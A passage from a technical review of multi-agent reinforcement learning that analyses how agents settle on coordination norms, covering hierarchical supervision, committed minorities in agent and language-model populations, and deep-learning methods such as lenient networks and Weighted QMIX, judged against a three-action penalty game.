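Yang and colleagues compared their method, hierarchical heuristic learning, with ordinary pairwise social learning and with an earlier supervised method that ignores the agents' roles. They averaged 1,000 runs of each method on four six-action games. All three methods solved a game that pays 1 for matching and −1 otherwise. In a game that rewards agents for choosing different actions, the earlier supervised method failed. In the two games with a mismatch penalty of 30, only hierarchical heuristic learning brought the average payoff to 10. Agents using the other two methods settled on a safe norm, and took longer to do so.

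An average payoff of 10 over 1,000 runs means nearly every run succeeded, but a few may have failed. If 1% of runs had ended at a safe norm, the average would have been 9.97, which looks the same as 10 on a chart.

The method took about as long on every kind of network. These are the average numbers of rounds before convergence:

| Game | Scale-free network | Small-world network | Random network | Ring | Grid |
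|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 149 | 141 | 146 | 144 | 142 |
| Game that rewards different actions | 144 | 141 | 136 | 146 | 141 |
| Mismatch penalty, fixed payoffs | 129 | 124 | 122 | 135 | 131 |
| Mismatch penalty, payoff noise | 163 | 162 | 162 | 157 | 153 |

Payoff noise added 22 to 40 rounds. The penalty did not slow the agents down, perhaps because the penalty games have only four best norms and the matching game has six.

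The longer version from 2018 repeats all 20 figures from 2016 unchanged, even though Yang and colleagues had by then replaced random clusters with clusters of agents that have the same number of neighbours. On a ring, where every agent has the same number of neighbours, the new grouping would put the whole population into one cluster. The figures probably come from the original runs, so the 2018 version does not independently confirm them.

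In a test with 100 agents and a mismatch penalty, convergence took 139 to 144 rounds whether agents had two neighbours or 99. With six neighbours it took 141 rounds, which is also hard to reconcile with the table above, where a small-world network with six neighbours on average took 124. This discrepancy doesn't change the main finding, which is that the number of neighbours matters little because reports link agents that never meet.

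Larger games took longer, but agents with up to 21 actions still converged within 1,000 rounds. Pairwise learners and the earlier supervised method did not converge within 10,000 rounds in games with more than six actions.

With 100 agents, convergence time fell as clusters grew to about 15 agents, then levelled off at around 100 rounds. About seven supervisors therefore did as well as one in charge of everyone. When Yang and colleagues disabled up to five supervisors, the population still reached a norm, though more slowly.

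Removing either the FMQ bonus or the supervisors made agents much slower to reach a best norm in the noise-free version of the three-action game. In the six-action game, removing either one made the method fail.

### Whether optimism explains the success

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that optimism overcomes the mismatch penalty and supervision speeds up agreement. Their equations only weakly support the claim about optimism. The supervisor's Q-value update, which they describe as following an "optimistic assumption", is the ordinary update and treats good and bad payoffs alike. The FMQ bonus is optimistic, but its size depends on the weight C, which is missing from the list of settings in both versions.

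C matters because standardizing removes the size of any difference between scores. In the noise-free three-action game, if agents choose at random and the supervisor has many reports and accurate averages, a and c outscore b only if C exceeds 9, as with a single FMQ learner. The supervisor therefore forbids a and c at C = 8 and forbids b at C = 10, although the scores differ by only 1 in each case.

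With payoff noise, b has the higher expected score at every C, regardless of how many reports arrive per round. A supervisor with accurate averages would therefore forbid both best norms almost immediately. The opposite happened in the tests, so something else must offset b's advantage.

The learning rate is one possible explanation. Yang and colleagues set it to 0.99, which makes each Q-value almost equal to the last payoff reported for that action. If agents play at random, the latest payoff for at least one of a and c is higher than b's 56% of the time, with or without noise. Averaging past payoffs would put b ahead almost every time. Fast learning therefore removes b's steady lead and gives the best norms a chance to spread in any round.

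Blending scores also helps a and c. If one supervisor scores a at 10 and its neighbour scores it at −30, both have a score of 9.3 after blending. This is close to taking the better of two results, as a lenient learner does, although blending also favours a lucky 14 at b in the same way.

Rules could then move agents from b to a. Once most supervisors forbid c, agents that play a no longer risk the mismatch penalty. With only a and b left, a is the better choice against an undecided partner, so agents have less reason to play b.

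This account fits the result at three actions, where agents without the FMQ bonus still reached a best norm. It does not explain how supervisors forbid c and keep a when the two look equally good, or why agents also need the bonus with six actions. Yang and colleagues did not test other learning rates or values of C. A useful replication would run the noisy three-action game at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.99, with and without the bonus, and count how many runs end at each norm. The researchers would also have to decide how to score an action that nobody played in a round, because the frequency formula then divides by zero.

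### What central reporting costs

If a population of 500 agents takes 160 rounds to converge, they send 80,000 reports and receive as many sets of instructions. They also give up some independence, since their supervisors can forbid actions.

Supervisors with this power could find the best norm much faster by giving orders. In the three-action game, they could have everyone play a in the first round, b in the second and c in the third. With 100 agents in 50 pairs, each norm would yield at least 50 separate payoff draws. The difference of 3 between a and b would then be 2.9 times its standard error. The supervisors would pool their averages, settle the tie between a and c alphabetically, and forbid the other two actions. A six-action game would take six rounds, or 36 if the best norm might require different actions from the two players.

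Such a trial requires all supervisors to follow one timetable and combine their results. Hierarchical heuristic learning is more attractive when they cannot do this, because each supervisor needs to contact only one neighbouring supervisor per round. A designer who already has a central coordinator has little reason to use hierarchical heuristic learning for a game this small.

Supervisors also concentrate risk. Yang and colleagues tested supervisors that stop working, but not ones that send bad advice or receive false reports. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention* (2025) intervenes on a single chosen agent instead of guiding all of them centrally, which is less of a burden.

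### Steering a population with fixed agents

A designer can also influence a population from within by adding fixed-strategy agents, which always play the same action. Paying some existing agents to stick to an action has the same effect.

Very few supervisors may be enough if they are present from the start. Franks, Griffiths and Anand (2013), in *Learning agent influence in MAS with complex social networks*, cite a result by Sen and Airiau in which four fixed agents in a population of 3,000 determined which of two norms emerged. At the start, the other agents have no settled habit, so a small influence can decide which norm they adopt.

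A fixed agent's influence also depends on its position in the network. Franks and colleagues placed one fixed agent among 1,000 learners that had to agree on a shared vocabulary. The learners' networks came from real data, including company emails and scientific collaborations. The fixed agent's vocabulary won about two runs in 100 from a random position and up to 60 in 100 from the best positions. The number of neighbours was a good guide to a position's influence, as was eigenvector centrality, which also counts how well connected those neighbours are. In one of the networks, fewer than 10% of positions had almost all the influence.

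The gains were smaller in a ten-action coordination game that paid 4 for matching and −1 otherwise, where three or four norms usually coexisted. They were also small in most artificial networks, so a placement plan that looks useless in a standard simulation may still work in a real network. *Convention Emergence and Influence in Dynamic Topologies* (Marchant, Griffiths and Leeke, 2015) proposes a placement measure called Life-Degree for networks whose links change over time.

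Supervisors make a population harder to influence through fixed agents placed among the learners. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the same number of fixed agents swayed supervised learners less than ordinary social learners, because supervisors' advice weakens the influence of neighbours. Fixed agents worked faster when they were supervisors themselves, which helps the designer but also helps anyone else who takes control of a supervisor.

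### Replacing a norm that already exists

Changing an established norm takes more agents. Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions*, let 1,000 Q-learners play a ten-action matching game for 5,000 rounds. They then turned the best-connected followers of the leading norm into fixed agents that played the second most popular action:

| Network | Fixed agents needed to replace the norm | How long 40 fixed agents had to stay |
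|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 40 | about 1,000 rounds |
| Small-world | 40 (70 to remove the old norm fully) | about 1,500 rounds |
| Random | 80 to 100 | not tested |

When 40 fixed agents left a scale-free network after only 500 rounds, the old norm quickly recovered. Larger groups used fewer agent-rounds in total because they finished much sooner, although the savings shrank as the group grew. Recruiting many agents for a short time is therefore cheaper if they are paid by the round, but if each receives a single fee, the smallest group that works is cheapest.

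Marchant and colleagues also tried to break a norm without promoting a particular replacement, by having fixed agents play various unpopular actions. Breaking the norm took 100 fixed agents in scale-free networks and 200 in small-world ones, and the norm that followed was unpredictable. This method would be a poor choice in the three-action game, because agents leaving b would again have to choose between a and c.

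Yang and colleagues (2018) ran the closest test to the three-action game. In the noise-free version, 100 supervised agents settled on action a after about 190 rounds. The experimenters then replaced the 20 agents with the highest eigenvector centrality with agents that always played action c, and by about round 450 the whole population played c. In a two-action matching game, however, reliable change required more than 50 fixed agents, and in games with more actions, late intervention eventually failed altogether.

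None of these experiments moved a population from a safe norm to a best one. In the three-action game, if partners meet at random and agents best-reply to the population as a whole, the move requires more than 41% of the population to be fixed a-players. Losses during the move are fairly small, because an a-player and a b-player who meet each earn 0 instead of 7, and nobody incurs the mismatch penalty unless somebody tries c.

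Moving between the two best norms is riskier. Suppose everyone plays c and the designer turns 30% of the agents into fixed a-players. The others now average −2 by playing c and 0 by playing b, so they switch to b. Once they have all switched, they average 4.9 by playing b and would average 3 by playing a, so they stay at b. Any share of fixed a-players between 25% and 41% replaces a best norm with the safe one in this way.

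By the same calculation, the 20 fixed agents in Yang's test should have had no effect. They probably succeeded because well-connected agents play more games than average and agents with a learning rate of 0.99 react strongly to a single bad payoff.

Arranging the fixed agents well can considerably reduce the number needed. On a ring where each agent has ten neighbours and best-replies to them, a short run of a-players can convert the b-players next to it one by one. Five adjacent a-players are enough if they are fixed. If the designer instead spread the fixed agents evenly around the ring, they would have to make up about 45% of the population.

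Learners must also be able to discover that action a has become the better choice. Suppose an agent stopped exploring early, when it valued a at −6.67. Even if all its partners now play a, it earns 0 on average by playing b, which still looks better than a, so it will never switch. The designer therefore has to restart exploration or reset the agents' estimates when the fixed agents arrive. Marchant's learners explored at a rate of 0.25 throughout, which made them easier to convert than agents whose exploration has faded.

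Two groups with different best norms can each earn less than a group at the safe norm, b, and still not change. If one group plays a, the other plays c, and a share q of each agent's games are with the other group, everyone earns 10 − 40q on average. This is less than the safe norm's 7 once q exceeds 7.5%, but an agent who switches to b alone gains only when q exceeds 25%. In a matching game without a safe norm, Yang and colleagues found that two groups of 100 always agreed when q was above 20% and sometimes diverged below that. More contact between groups may therefore lead them to agree in the three-action game, but they may agree on b.

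### Committed minorities among people and language models

Researchers who study people call fixed agents a committed minority, and they call the share needed to overturn a convention the critical mass. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had groups of people establish a convention and then exposed them to a minority that promoted another. Minorities that reached the critical mass consistently overturned the convention. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) puts the threshold from these experiments at 25%.

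Ashery and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with language models. Pairs of agents, drawn at random from a population of 24 or 48, each chose a name and earned 100 points for matching or lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw only its last few games. After everyone had settled on one of two names, the experimenters added committed agents that always chose the other. The critical mass, the share of committed agents needed to switch the population, ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agents abandoned one of the names without any committed agents.

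The names were worth the same, but the models' populations favoured certain names even when individual agents showed no initial preference, and these names were harder to displace. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports the same asymmetry with four other models. In a model of large DeepSeek populations, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%.

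These thresholds do not carry over to the three-action game. The language-model games have a moderate mismatch penalty, no safe option, and conventions with equal payoffs. In such a game, an agent that knew exactly what everyone else played would switch only when at least half of the others had switched, however large the penalty.

Some human experiments come closer by penalizing the first player to switch. In the game in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, a player who keeps to the current norm gets 100 points, while one who switches alone gets 20. An agent at b is in a similar position, since it gives up its whole payoff of 7 if it tries a alone. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* also studies groups under pressure to keep a harmful norm, but its players' preferences change gradually, whereas the three-action game's payoffs stay the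 same.

Short memories are one reason a small minority can succeed. By chance, some agents meet several committed agents in a row and switch, which makes the new action more common in everyone else's memory. The table gives the share of fixed a-players needed to move a large population from b to a, if partners meet at random and each agent best-replies to the last partners it remembers:

| Partners that each agent remembers | Fixed a-players needed |
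|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 31% |
| the whole population | 41% |

Short memories also make a best norm much easier to lose. If agents remember three partners, about 4% of the population playing c is enough to drive the rest from a to b, compared with 25% if they know what the whole population plays. A designer could shorten the agents' memories to help them leave b, then lengthen them again once they have settled on a.

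Flint and colleagues also found that a committed group can sometimes succeed with fewer agents by promoting an intermediate convention first. In one Qwen population, a committed group of 14% was enough if it briefly promoted a third word before switching to its target, while the direct route took 17%. If the group switched too late, the population settled on the third word instead. Fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate convention reduced the total number of committed agents needed across both steps.

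In the three-action game, moving a population from c to a through b, the natural intermediate step, does not reduce the number of fixed a-players needed. A population whose members know what everyone plays leaves c when 25% of them are fixed a-players, but it leaves b only when 41% are. A designer who cannot recruit 41% should not try to move a population away from c, since c has the same payoff as a.

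## Neural-network learners and tasks with many steps

The learners described so far keep a separate number for each action. A robot that works from camera images, or a pair of agents walking around a large grid, meets far too many situations for a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the agent's observation as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Similar observations get similar values, so the agent can act sensibly in situations it has never met. These learners are still drawn towards the safe norm, and they have more trouble telling payoff noise from a partner's mistakes, because payoffs arrive late and the agent trains partly on old experience.

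### Late penalties and old experience

In a task with many steps, the agent moves its estimate for an action towards a target that includes the future:

target = r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next situation)

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later payoffs count for less. Suppose two agents choose a, b or c at the start of an errand and receive the payoff of the three-action game 20 steps later. With γ = 0.95, matching on a is worth 3.6 at the moment of choice, matching on b is worth 2.5, and playing a against c is worth −10.8. The ranking is unchanged, but a now leads b by only 1.1, and events during the 20 steps add noise to that difference.

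The target uses the best-rated next action, so a penalty that the agent can still avoid does not lower the values of earlier steps. Once an irrevocable choice makes the penalty unavoidable, it lowers the value of that choice and then of the steps that led to it.

Deep learners also keep a replay memory, a store of past steps that they sample at random for training. Reusing experience helps a single agent learn efficiently, but in a group, many of the stored payoffs come from partners who have since changed. Suppose a memory holds an agent's last 1,000 plays of a, all against a partner choosing uniformly at random, and the partner then switches to a for good. The stored payoffs average −6.67 at the switch, and about 540 new plays must replace old ones before the average passes b's 2.33. A tabular learner with a learning rate of 0.1 needs eight new plays to raise its estimate for a by the same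 amount.

### Hysteretic and lenient networks

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied hysteretic learning to deep networks in 2017. Lyu and Amato describe the method as synchronizing the agents' replay memories so that partners train on experiences from the same time steps.

*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) tested such networks on a transport task. Two agents leave a room, stand on either side of a load and carry it to a drop zone. The load moves only when both choose the same direction. In a version with two drop zones, the first always gives a reward of 0.8, while the second gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 otherwise, an average of 0.76. This tests whether optimistic agents are misled by the second zone's lucky rewards. A mismatch only delays the agents, so the task lacks the heavy penalty of the three-action game.

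Hysteretic networks with a ratio of 0.7 between the two learning rates settled on the better zone in 42.5% of 40 runs. The resting-value calculation for hysteretic learners may explain this result. An agent with that ratio values the second zone at 0.81, just above the first zone's certain 0.8, and would prefer the first zone only if the ratio exceeded 0.75. But no single ratio suited both the choice of zone and the carrying, because networks with ratios above 0.7 often failed to coordinate even when payoffs were fixed. In a layout with narrow passages, agents with a ratio of 0.5 needed 45 steps per delivery at the end of training, and agents with a ratio of 0.6 needed 705.

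Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues therefore varied the ratio within an episode, which is one full run of the task. They used 0.9 near the end, where the payoff arrives, and lower ratios for earlier steps. At 0.9 the second zone is worth 0.78, so the agent ranks the zones correctly, while the lower ratios keep it optimistic about the carrying. The share of successful runs rose to 77.5%.

Their lenient network applies the same reasoning to temperatures. It groups similar observations and keeps a temperature for each group and action. After each episode, the agent works backwards through the steps and lowers the temperatures of the last actions fastest. With the default settings, the final action's temperature falls by about 1% per episode, and that of an action 50 steps earlier falls by less than 0.1%. A slowly falling cap on all temperatures ensures that they all fall eventually. The agent stores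 the current degree of lenience with each step in its memory and uses it to decide whether a low target may reduce the estimate. Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues got poor results when they instead used lenience to decide which steps could enter the memory.

Lenient networks with ordinary exploration chose the better zone in 75% of runs. When the temperatures also controlled exploration, the best settings reached 100%, but they took about 1.7 million more steps per run than slightly faster cooling. The result depended heavily on the settings. In preliminary trials, adding a popular form of replay that favours surprising experiences made the agents consistently settle on the worse zone.

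### Discarding payoffs below a learned range

Hysteretic and lenient learners discount low payoffs whatever the cause. Palmer and colleagues' method, negative update intervals, instead tries to learn how low payoffs can be when both agents coordinate. It treats anything lower as the result of a mismatch and discards it, then averages the rest as usual.

The agent sorts its episodes by the main decision it took in each, such as which tool it picked up. For each decision it keeps a range of payoffs and a separate replay memory, and it proceeds as follows:

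1. During an initial period of random exploration, it records the highest payoff for each decision. Both ends of the range start there.
2. Whenever an episode's payoff comes close to the highest, it lowers the bottom of the range slightly. Episodes that end in a mismatch leave the bottom where it is.
3. It also tracks the mean and standard deviation of recent payoffs for the decision, including those of discarded episodes.
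4. It stores an episode only if the payoff is at least as high as both the bottom of the range and the recent mean minus one standard deviation.

In the three-action game with payoff noise, matching on a yields 8 or 12, and every mismatch involving a yields 5 or less. If the range for a has widened to 8–12, the filter therefore keeps only the matched payoffs, which average 10. The range for b is 0–14, which includes the matched payoffs of 0 and 14 but also the payoffs of 5 from some mismatches. Against a uniform partner, these average 6. The filter therefore ranks a above b, by 10 to 6, while hysteretic and lenient learners rank b above a at every setting. The filter succeeds because it keeps the payoff of 0 from matching on b, which an optimistic learner mostly ignores.

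The advantage depends on a gap between the worst matched payoff and the mismatch penalty, and on how the bottom of the range falls. Palmer and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.995 but no formula. If a programmer multiplies the bottom by 0.995 each time, the bottom of the range for b approaches zero but never reaches it, so the agent discards every payoff of 0 and the safe norm appears to be worth 14. Adding 40 to all payoffs avoids this because the range for b then includes its lower payoff after about 60 reductions.

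Once agents have settled, the lower limit, which is the recent mean minus one standard deviation, matters more. It is 8 at norm a and 0 at norm b, equal to the lower of the two matched payoffs in each case. Chance will push the limit above that payoff about half the time, and the filter will then discard the payoff. If the agent loses half of its lower payoffs this way, it values a at 10.7 and b at 9.3, so it still ranks them correctly. The filter does not break the tie between a and c.

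### The Apprentice Firemen test

Palmer and colleagues adapted the climbing game into a task where agents move through a grid. Two firemen each pick up an explosive device, an extinguisher or a fire blanket, then meet at a fire. They receive a payoff only when both stand next to it. In the version with fixed payoffs, two explosives yield 0.8, two extinguishers 0.6 and two blankets 0.4, while an explosive with an extinguisher yields −1. In the partially random version, two extinguishers yield 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so they sometimes yield more than the best outcome, two explosives. A third version makes all payoffs random.

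Early on, trained agents holding incompatible tools learned to delay the penalty by staying away from the fire. Palmer and colleagues therefore ended each episode after 10,000 steps with a payoff of −1.

They used two layouts. In the first, the agents can watch each other pick up equipment, so one agent can choose first and the other can match its choice. In the second, each agent chooses alone, as in the original game. They ran each method 30 times per setting, for 5,000 episodes, and gave the lenient networks another 5,000 because their temperatures fell slowly.

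With fixed payoffs, hysteretic networks with a ratio of 0.5 mostly found the best outcome, while those with a ratio of 0.9 drifted to the blankets when choosing alone. With random payoffs, the optimism that had helped at 0.5 drew agents towards worse equipment. Lenient networks coped with random payoffs when the agents could see each other. When the agents chose alone, these networks coped with partially random payoffs but struggled when all payoffs were random. Networks with negative update intervals mostly reached the best outcome in every setting, although a couple of runs faltered when all payoffs were random and the agents chose alone.

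Seeing the partner's choice often mattered as much as the learning rule. Hysteretic networks with ratios of 0.7 and 0.9 reached the best outcome in many runs when agents could watch each other, but in only two runs, both at 0.7, when they could not. A designer who can let one agent see the other commit first may not need a more elaborate learner.

Palmer and colleagues also added ten civilians who wander and block paths. The values of the three tools then fluctuated enough for the extinguisher to overtake the explosive at times, and the agents went through long periods of mismatches. Agents with the filter recovered because they kept discarding mismatched episodes. Lenient agents that cooled quickly had no lenience left when such a period came, while those that cooled slowly had not settled after 10,000 episodes.

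This is the most relevant deep-learning test for the three-action game, since it combines a heavy penalty, misleading payoffs and agents that learn separately. However, it has only one best outcome, and the agents needed a reliable way to label each episode, in this case by the tool the agent had carried. Lyu and Amato object that this requirement, together with the restriction to two players, makes the filter unsuitable for general use. In the three-action game the label is the agent's own action, but in a longer task someone has to choose which decisions to base the label on.

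### Likelihoods and remembered instances

Lyu and Amato's method does not need such labels because it evaluates each new target by its likelihood under the agent's estimated distribution of returns. The agent learns less from an unlikely target only if that target would lower the estimate. As a situation becomes familiar, targets fit the distribution better and the learning rate rises automatically. Lyu and Amato report that their agents learned faster and reached the best joint behaviour more often than agents trained with earlier methods.

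In the three-action game, this should help an agent stay at a best norm. If its partner nearly always plays a, almost all payoffs are 8 or 12, and a rare −40 is an outlier. It should help much less at the start, because a partner that chooses actions uniformly at random makes −40 as common as 12.

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2023), in *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models*, replaced the network with a model of human memory. Their agent stores instances, each with a situation, an action and an outcome. It values an action by averaging the stored outcomes, with more weight on recent or frequent ones. One version uses ordinary updates, and others add hysteresis or lenience.

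Nguyen and colleagues compared these agents with deep networks on the transport task, using four pairs of drop zones. The percentages give the share of all training episodes in which agents delivered to the better zone:

| Better zone | Other zone | Best instance-based learner | Best deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.8 | 1 (60%) or 0.4; average 0.76 | ordinary, 80% | lenient, 33% |
| always 0.8 | 7 (10%) or 0.06; average 0.75 | ordinary, 94% | hysteretic, 82% |
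| 4 (80%) or 0; average 3.2 | always 3 | hysteretic, 64% | hysteretic, 24% |
| 32 (10%) or 0; average 3.2 | always 3 | hysteretic, 29% | ordinary, 4% |

Hysteresis helped the instance-based learners when the better zone was risky and hurt them when it was safe, where they managed only 16% and 31%. The three-action game is closer to the first row, because the norm with the lower average payoff also has the more variable one.

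The comparison favours fast learners. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes, compared with 5,000 in the tests by Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues, and the score includes the early episodes. The exploration rate started at 1 and shrank by 0.1% per episode, so it was still 0.37 at the end. The results therefore reflect how quickly the agents learned more than where the deep networks would have settled. Like the earlier transport tests, these experiments had no heavy mismatch penalty.

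### Why separate values add up to b

Many designers train agents in a simulator, where the designers can see every agent's observations and actions, and then let each agent act on only its own observations. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution. It removes the main difficulty for independent learners, because a simulator can record which pair of actions produced each payoff and average out the noise for each pair.

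The trained agents still have to choose separately. Value decomposition networks, or VDN, make this easy by writing the value of a joint action as a sum of one value per agent:

Q(x, y) = Q₁(x) + Q₂(y)

Each agent can then pick the action with its own highest value, and their joint choice has the highest sum. But a sum cannot represent the noise-free version of the three-action game. In any sum, the values of (a,a) and (c,c) must add up to the same total as those of (a,c) and (c,a), because both totals contain the same four terms. In the game, the totals are 20 and −60.

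*QMIX* (2018) introduced a more flexible rule that lets a network combine the agents' values in any way, provided the total never falls when one agent's value rises. Under this "monotonic" mixing, each agent must still rank its actions in the same order whatever its partner does. QMIX therefore cannot exactly represent the payoffs of the three-action game, where a is better than c against a partner who plays a but worse against one who plays c.

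The table shows the closest fit that each rule can give to the nine average payoffs, if every pair counts equally and the fit minimizes the squared error:

| Agent 1, agent 2 | True average | Closest sum | Closest monotonic mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 10 | −9.67 | −3.33 |
| c, c | 10 | −9.67 | −3.33 |
| b, b | 7 | 8.33 | 7 |
| a, c | −30 | −9.67 | −3.33 |
| c, a | −30 | −9.67 | −30 |
| exactly one plays b | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |

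Both fits rank b first, though they start from the correct payoffs. The error comes from the form of the value function, so more data or exploration of every pair would not remove it. (For the monotonic mix, swapping the values of (a,c) and (c,a) gives an equally good fit.)

### Giving the best joint actions more weight

In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trace the problem to the equal weighting of errors. An agent needs to know which joint action is best, but misjudging how bad the others are matters little. They therefore give full weight to errors on promising joint actions and a small weight α to the rest. They also train a second network without the monotonic restriction to supply more accurate targets.

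They illustrate the failure of equal weights with a different matrix, in which the payoff is 8 at the best pair, −12 when one agent leaves it and 0 elsewhere. Their printed fit assigns −12 to the best pair, with a squared error of 400. But a monotonic mix can assign 8 to that pair and −6 to all others, with an error of 288. The three-action game is a sounder example because its closest monotonic fit that ranks a best norm first has an error of 1,433, compared with 1,067 for the fit in the table.

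According to their theorems, a small enough α makes the best joint action rank highest in an idealized version that knows every value. Two norms tied for best complicate this. Suppose the mix values both (a,a) and (c,c) at 10. If agent 1 ranks a at least as high as c, then (a,c) must be worth at least as much as (c,c), which is 10. If it ranks c higher, then (c,a) must be worth at least as much as (a,a), which is also 10. Putting full weight on both norms therefore makes a mismatch between them look at least as good as either one.

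Payoff noise can cause errors in the practical version too. The optimistic one of its two weightings gives a sampled target full weight whenever it exceeds the current estimate. In a single-round game, the target is the payoff, so a lucky 14 at b counts fully and an unlucky 0 counts α times as much. This is the same as hysteretic learning, and the settled norms are in the right order only if α exceeds 0.25.

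Rashid and colleagues tested the method on a hunting task in which eight agents chase prey and lose 2 points whenever one attempts a capture alone. QMIX never learned to earn a positive score. QPLEX also failed, even though it can represent any joint value, so being able to represent the best outcome did not guarantee that agents would learn it. Both weightings solved the task faster than QTRAN, an earlier method with a less restricted value function. In battles in the video game StarCraft, the weighted methods coped better with long exploration, but on one difficult map they did worse than QMIX until the researchers changed the design of the second network.

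### Assuming that partners will match

Another way to use shared training is to evaluate each action against the partner's best matching action instead of the partner's current behaviour. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) does this with an actor network, which chooses an agent's actions, and a critic network, which estimates the value of joint actions. The method applies to games in which all agents prefer the same outcomes.

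Their example is a stag hunt in which both agents earn 4 if they both choose A and 2 if they both choose B. If they choose differently, the agent who chose A earns 0 and the one who chose B earns 3. Against a partner who chooses each action half the time, A averages 2 and B averages 2.5, so an ordinary learner moves towards B. The Pareto version assumes that the partner will make the choice most favourable to the learner, so it values A at 4 and B at 3 however the partner actually behaves.

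In the three-action game, the method assigns a value of 10 to a, 7 to b and 10 to c. Payoff noise does not change these values once the critic is accurate, because the critic averages the payoffs for each pair of actions before the method picks the best one.

The values for a and c are still equal, and the rule ignores mismatches during training, so it does nothing to make the agents agree. If both agents use the same critic, a small error that ranks (a,a) above (c,c) will push both towards a. If they use separate critics, one agent could learn to choose a and the other c.

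Christianos and colleagues report that the method reached a best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-by-two games of this kind and in three larger games from Claus and Boutilier, all with fixed payoffs. It was the only one of eight methods to solve all three of their more complex tasks. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so they added a version that approximates the critic with a graph of pairwise values. This version earned the second-highest returns.

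Optimistic policy gradients, such as the one derived in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking*, are milder because the designer sets how favourable a partner the agent imagines. At the extreme setting, with average payoffs for every pair, they give the same ranking as the Pareto method.

### Sharing information at the moment of acting

Some recent methods let agents exchange information after training as well. *Action-Graph Policies* (February 2026) builds a graph with one node for every action of every agent. Before each decision, the nodes exchange messages through an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight each node should give to the others. Each agent receives a summary of how its possible actions fit with those of the other agents, and then all agents act simultaneously.

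The main test has six agents, each with a private number between 0 and 1. The team earns 1 if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act, and −1 otherwise. If each agent acts only when its own number exceeds a common threshold, the team can succeed at most 33% of the time. Over five trials per method, earlier methods succeeded between 23% and 45% of the time, while action-graph policies succeeded 95.7% of the time. Action-graph policies did about as well when a further penalty applied to agents with similar numbers. Without connections between different agents' actions, their performance fell to the level of the earlier methods.

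These are not climbing or penalty games, and the numbers and actions fully determine the payoff. The selection task is also hard for a different reason than the three-action game, because an agent needs to know the others' private numbers every time. Agents in the three-action game need no messages once they always play *a*, but learning to do so is difficult. Messages could settle the choice between *a* and *c*, but so could a rule agreed in advance.

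*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the climbing and penalty games themselves. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, writes each agent's policy as a short program. It reads the partner's source code, writes a program in response, and revises that program using the payoffs and any error messages. The two agents take turns, and the procedure keeps the pair of programs that earned the most.

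In the climbing game the agents reached the best outcome, a payoff of 11 each, almost immediately, and in the penalty game they needed a single update. All payoffs were fixed. On a harder task, in which agents gather food on a grid, performance varied widely and fell in later updates.

Replying to the partner's code cannot by itself explain the success, because if the partner's program always plays the action of a worse equilibrium, the best reply is to play that action too. The language model may identify the best outcome from the description of the game included in its prompts. That would be a sensible way to solve a known game, but it differs from learning by trial and error when payoffs are unknown and noisy.

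The methods differ as follows in what agents must share and in whether the tests described here had random payoffs:

| Method | Shared during training | Shared when acting | Payoffs in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteretic and lenient networks | at most the timing of stored steps | nothing | fixed and random |
| Instance-based learners | nothing | nothing | random |
| Negative update intervals | nothing, but each episode needs a label | nothing | fixed and random |
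| Weighted QMIX | all observations and actions | nothing | fixed penalty |
| Pareto actor-critic | all observations and actions | nothing | fixed in the matrix games |
| Action-graph policies | all observations and actions | messages before every action | fixed in the selection task |
| Policy-conditioned policies | the partner's source code | nothing further | fixed in the matrix games |

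## Testing a learner and judging its results

A method that coordinates well with fixed payoffs can fail when payoffs vary, so a designer should add the difficulties of the three-action game one at a time. If a learner faces all of them at once and fails, the designer will struggle to tell why.

### Adding one difficulty at a time

The first three stages differ only in their payoff noise:

1. Every payoff is fixed, as in the noise-free version.
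2. Matching on b pays 0 or 14, and all other payoffs stay fixed.
3. Every payoff is random, as in the full game.

Running two familiar learning rules can check the test. In the noise-free version, distributed Q-learners that keep their current action in a tie should reach a best norm in every run. If they don't, the code has an error or the runs are too short. Ordinary Q-learners should mostly end at b. If they also reach a best norm, the test is too easy to show that a new rule helps.

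The middle stage separates rules that fail for different reasons. The table gives the values that two of the optimistic rules assign to a and b against a uniform partner:

| Stage | Hysteretic, ratio 0.05: a | Hysteretic: b | FMQ, C = 10: a | FMQ: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payoffs | 7.7 | 6.4 | 26.7 | 25.7 |
| Noise only when both play b | 7.7 | 11.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 |
| Noise everywhere | 7.7 | 11.2 | 13.3 | 25.7 |

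Hysteretic learners prefer b from the second stage because of its occasional payoff of 14. FMQ learners prefer b only at the third stage, when a's best payoff becomes as rare as b's. The two rules failed in the same order on the noisy climbing games.

Adding noise to a game's rewards should leave their averages unchanged. In the larger penalty game of Matignon and colleagues, the reward for the lesser outcome is 2 in the fixed version and either 12 or 6 in the noisy one. Its average rises from 2 to 9, so a drop in success between the two versions could come from the noise or from the smaller gap between the outcomes' average rewards.

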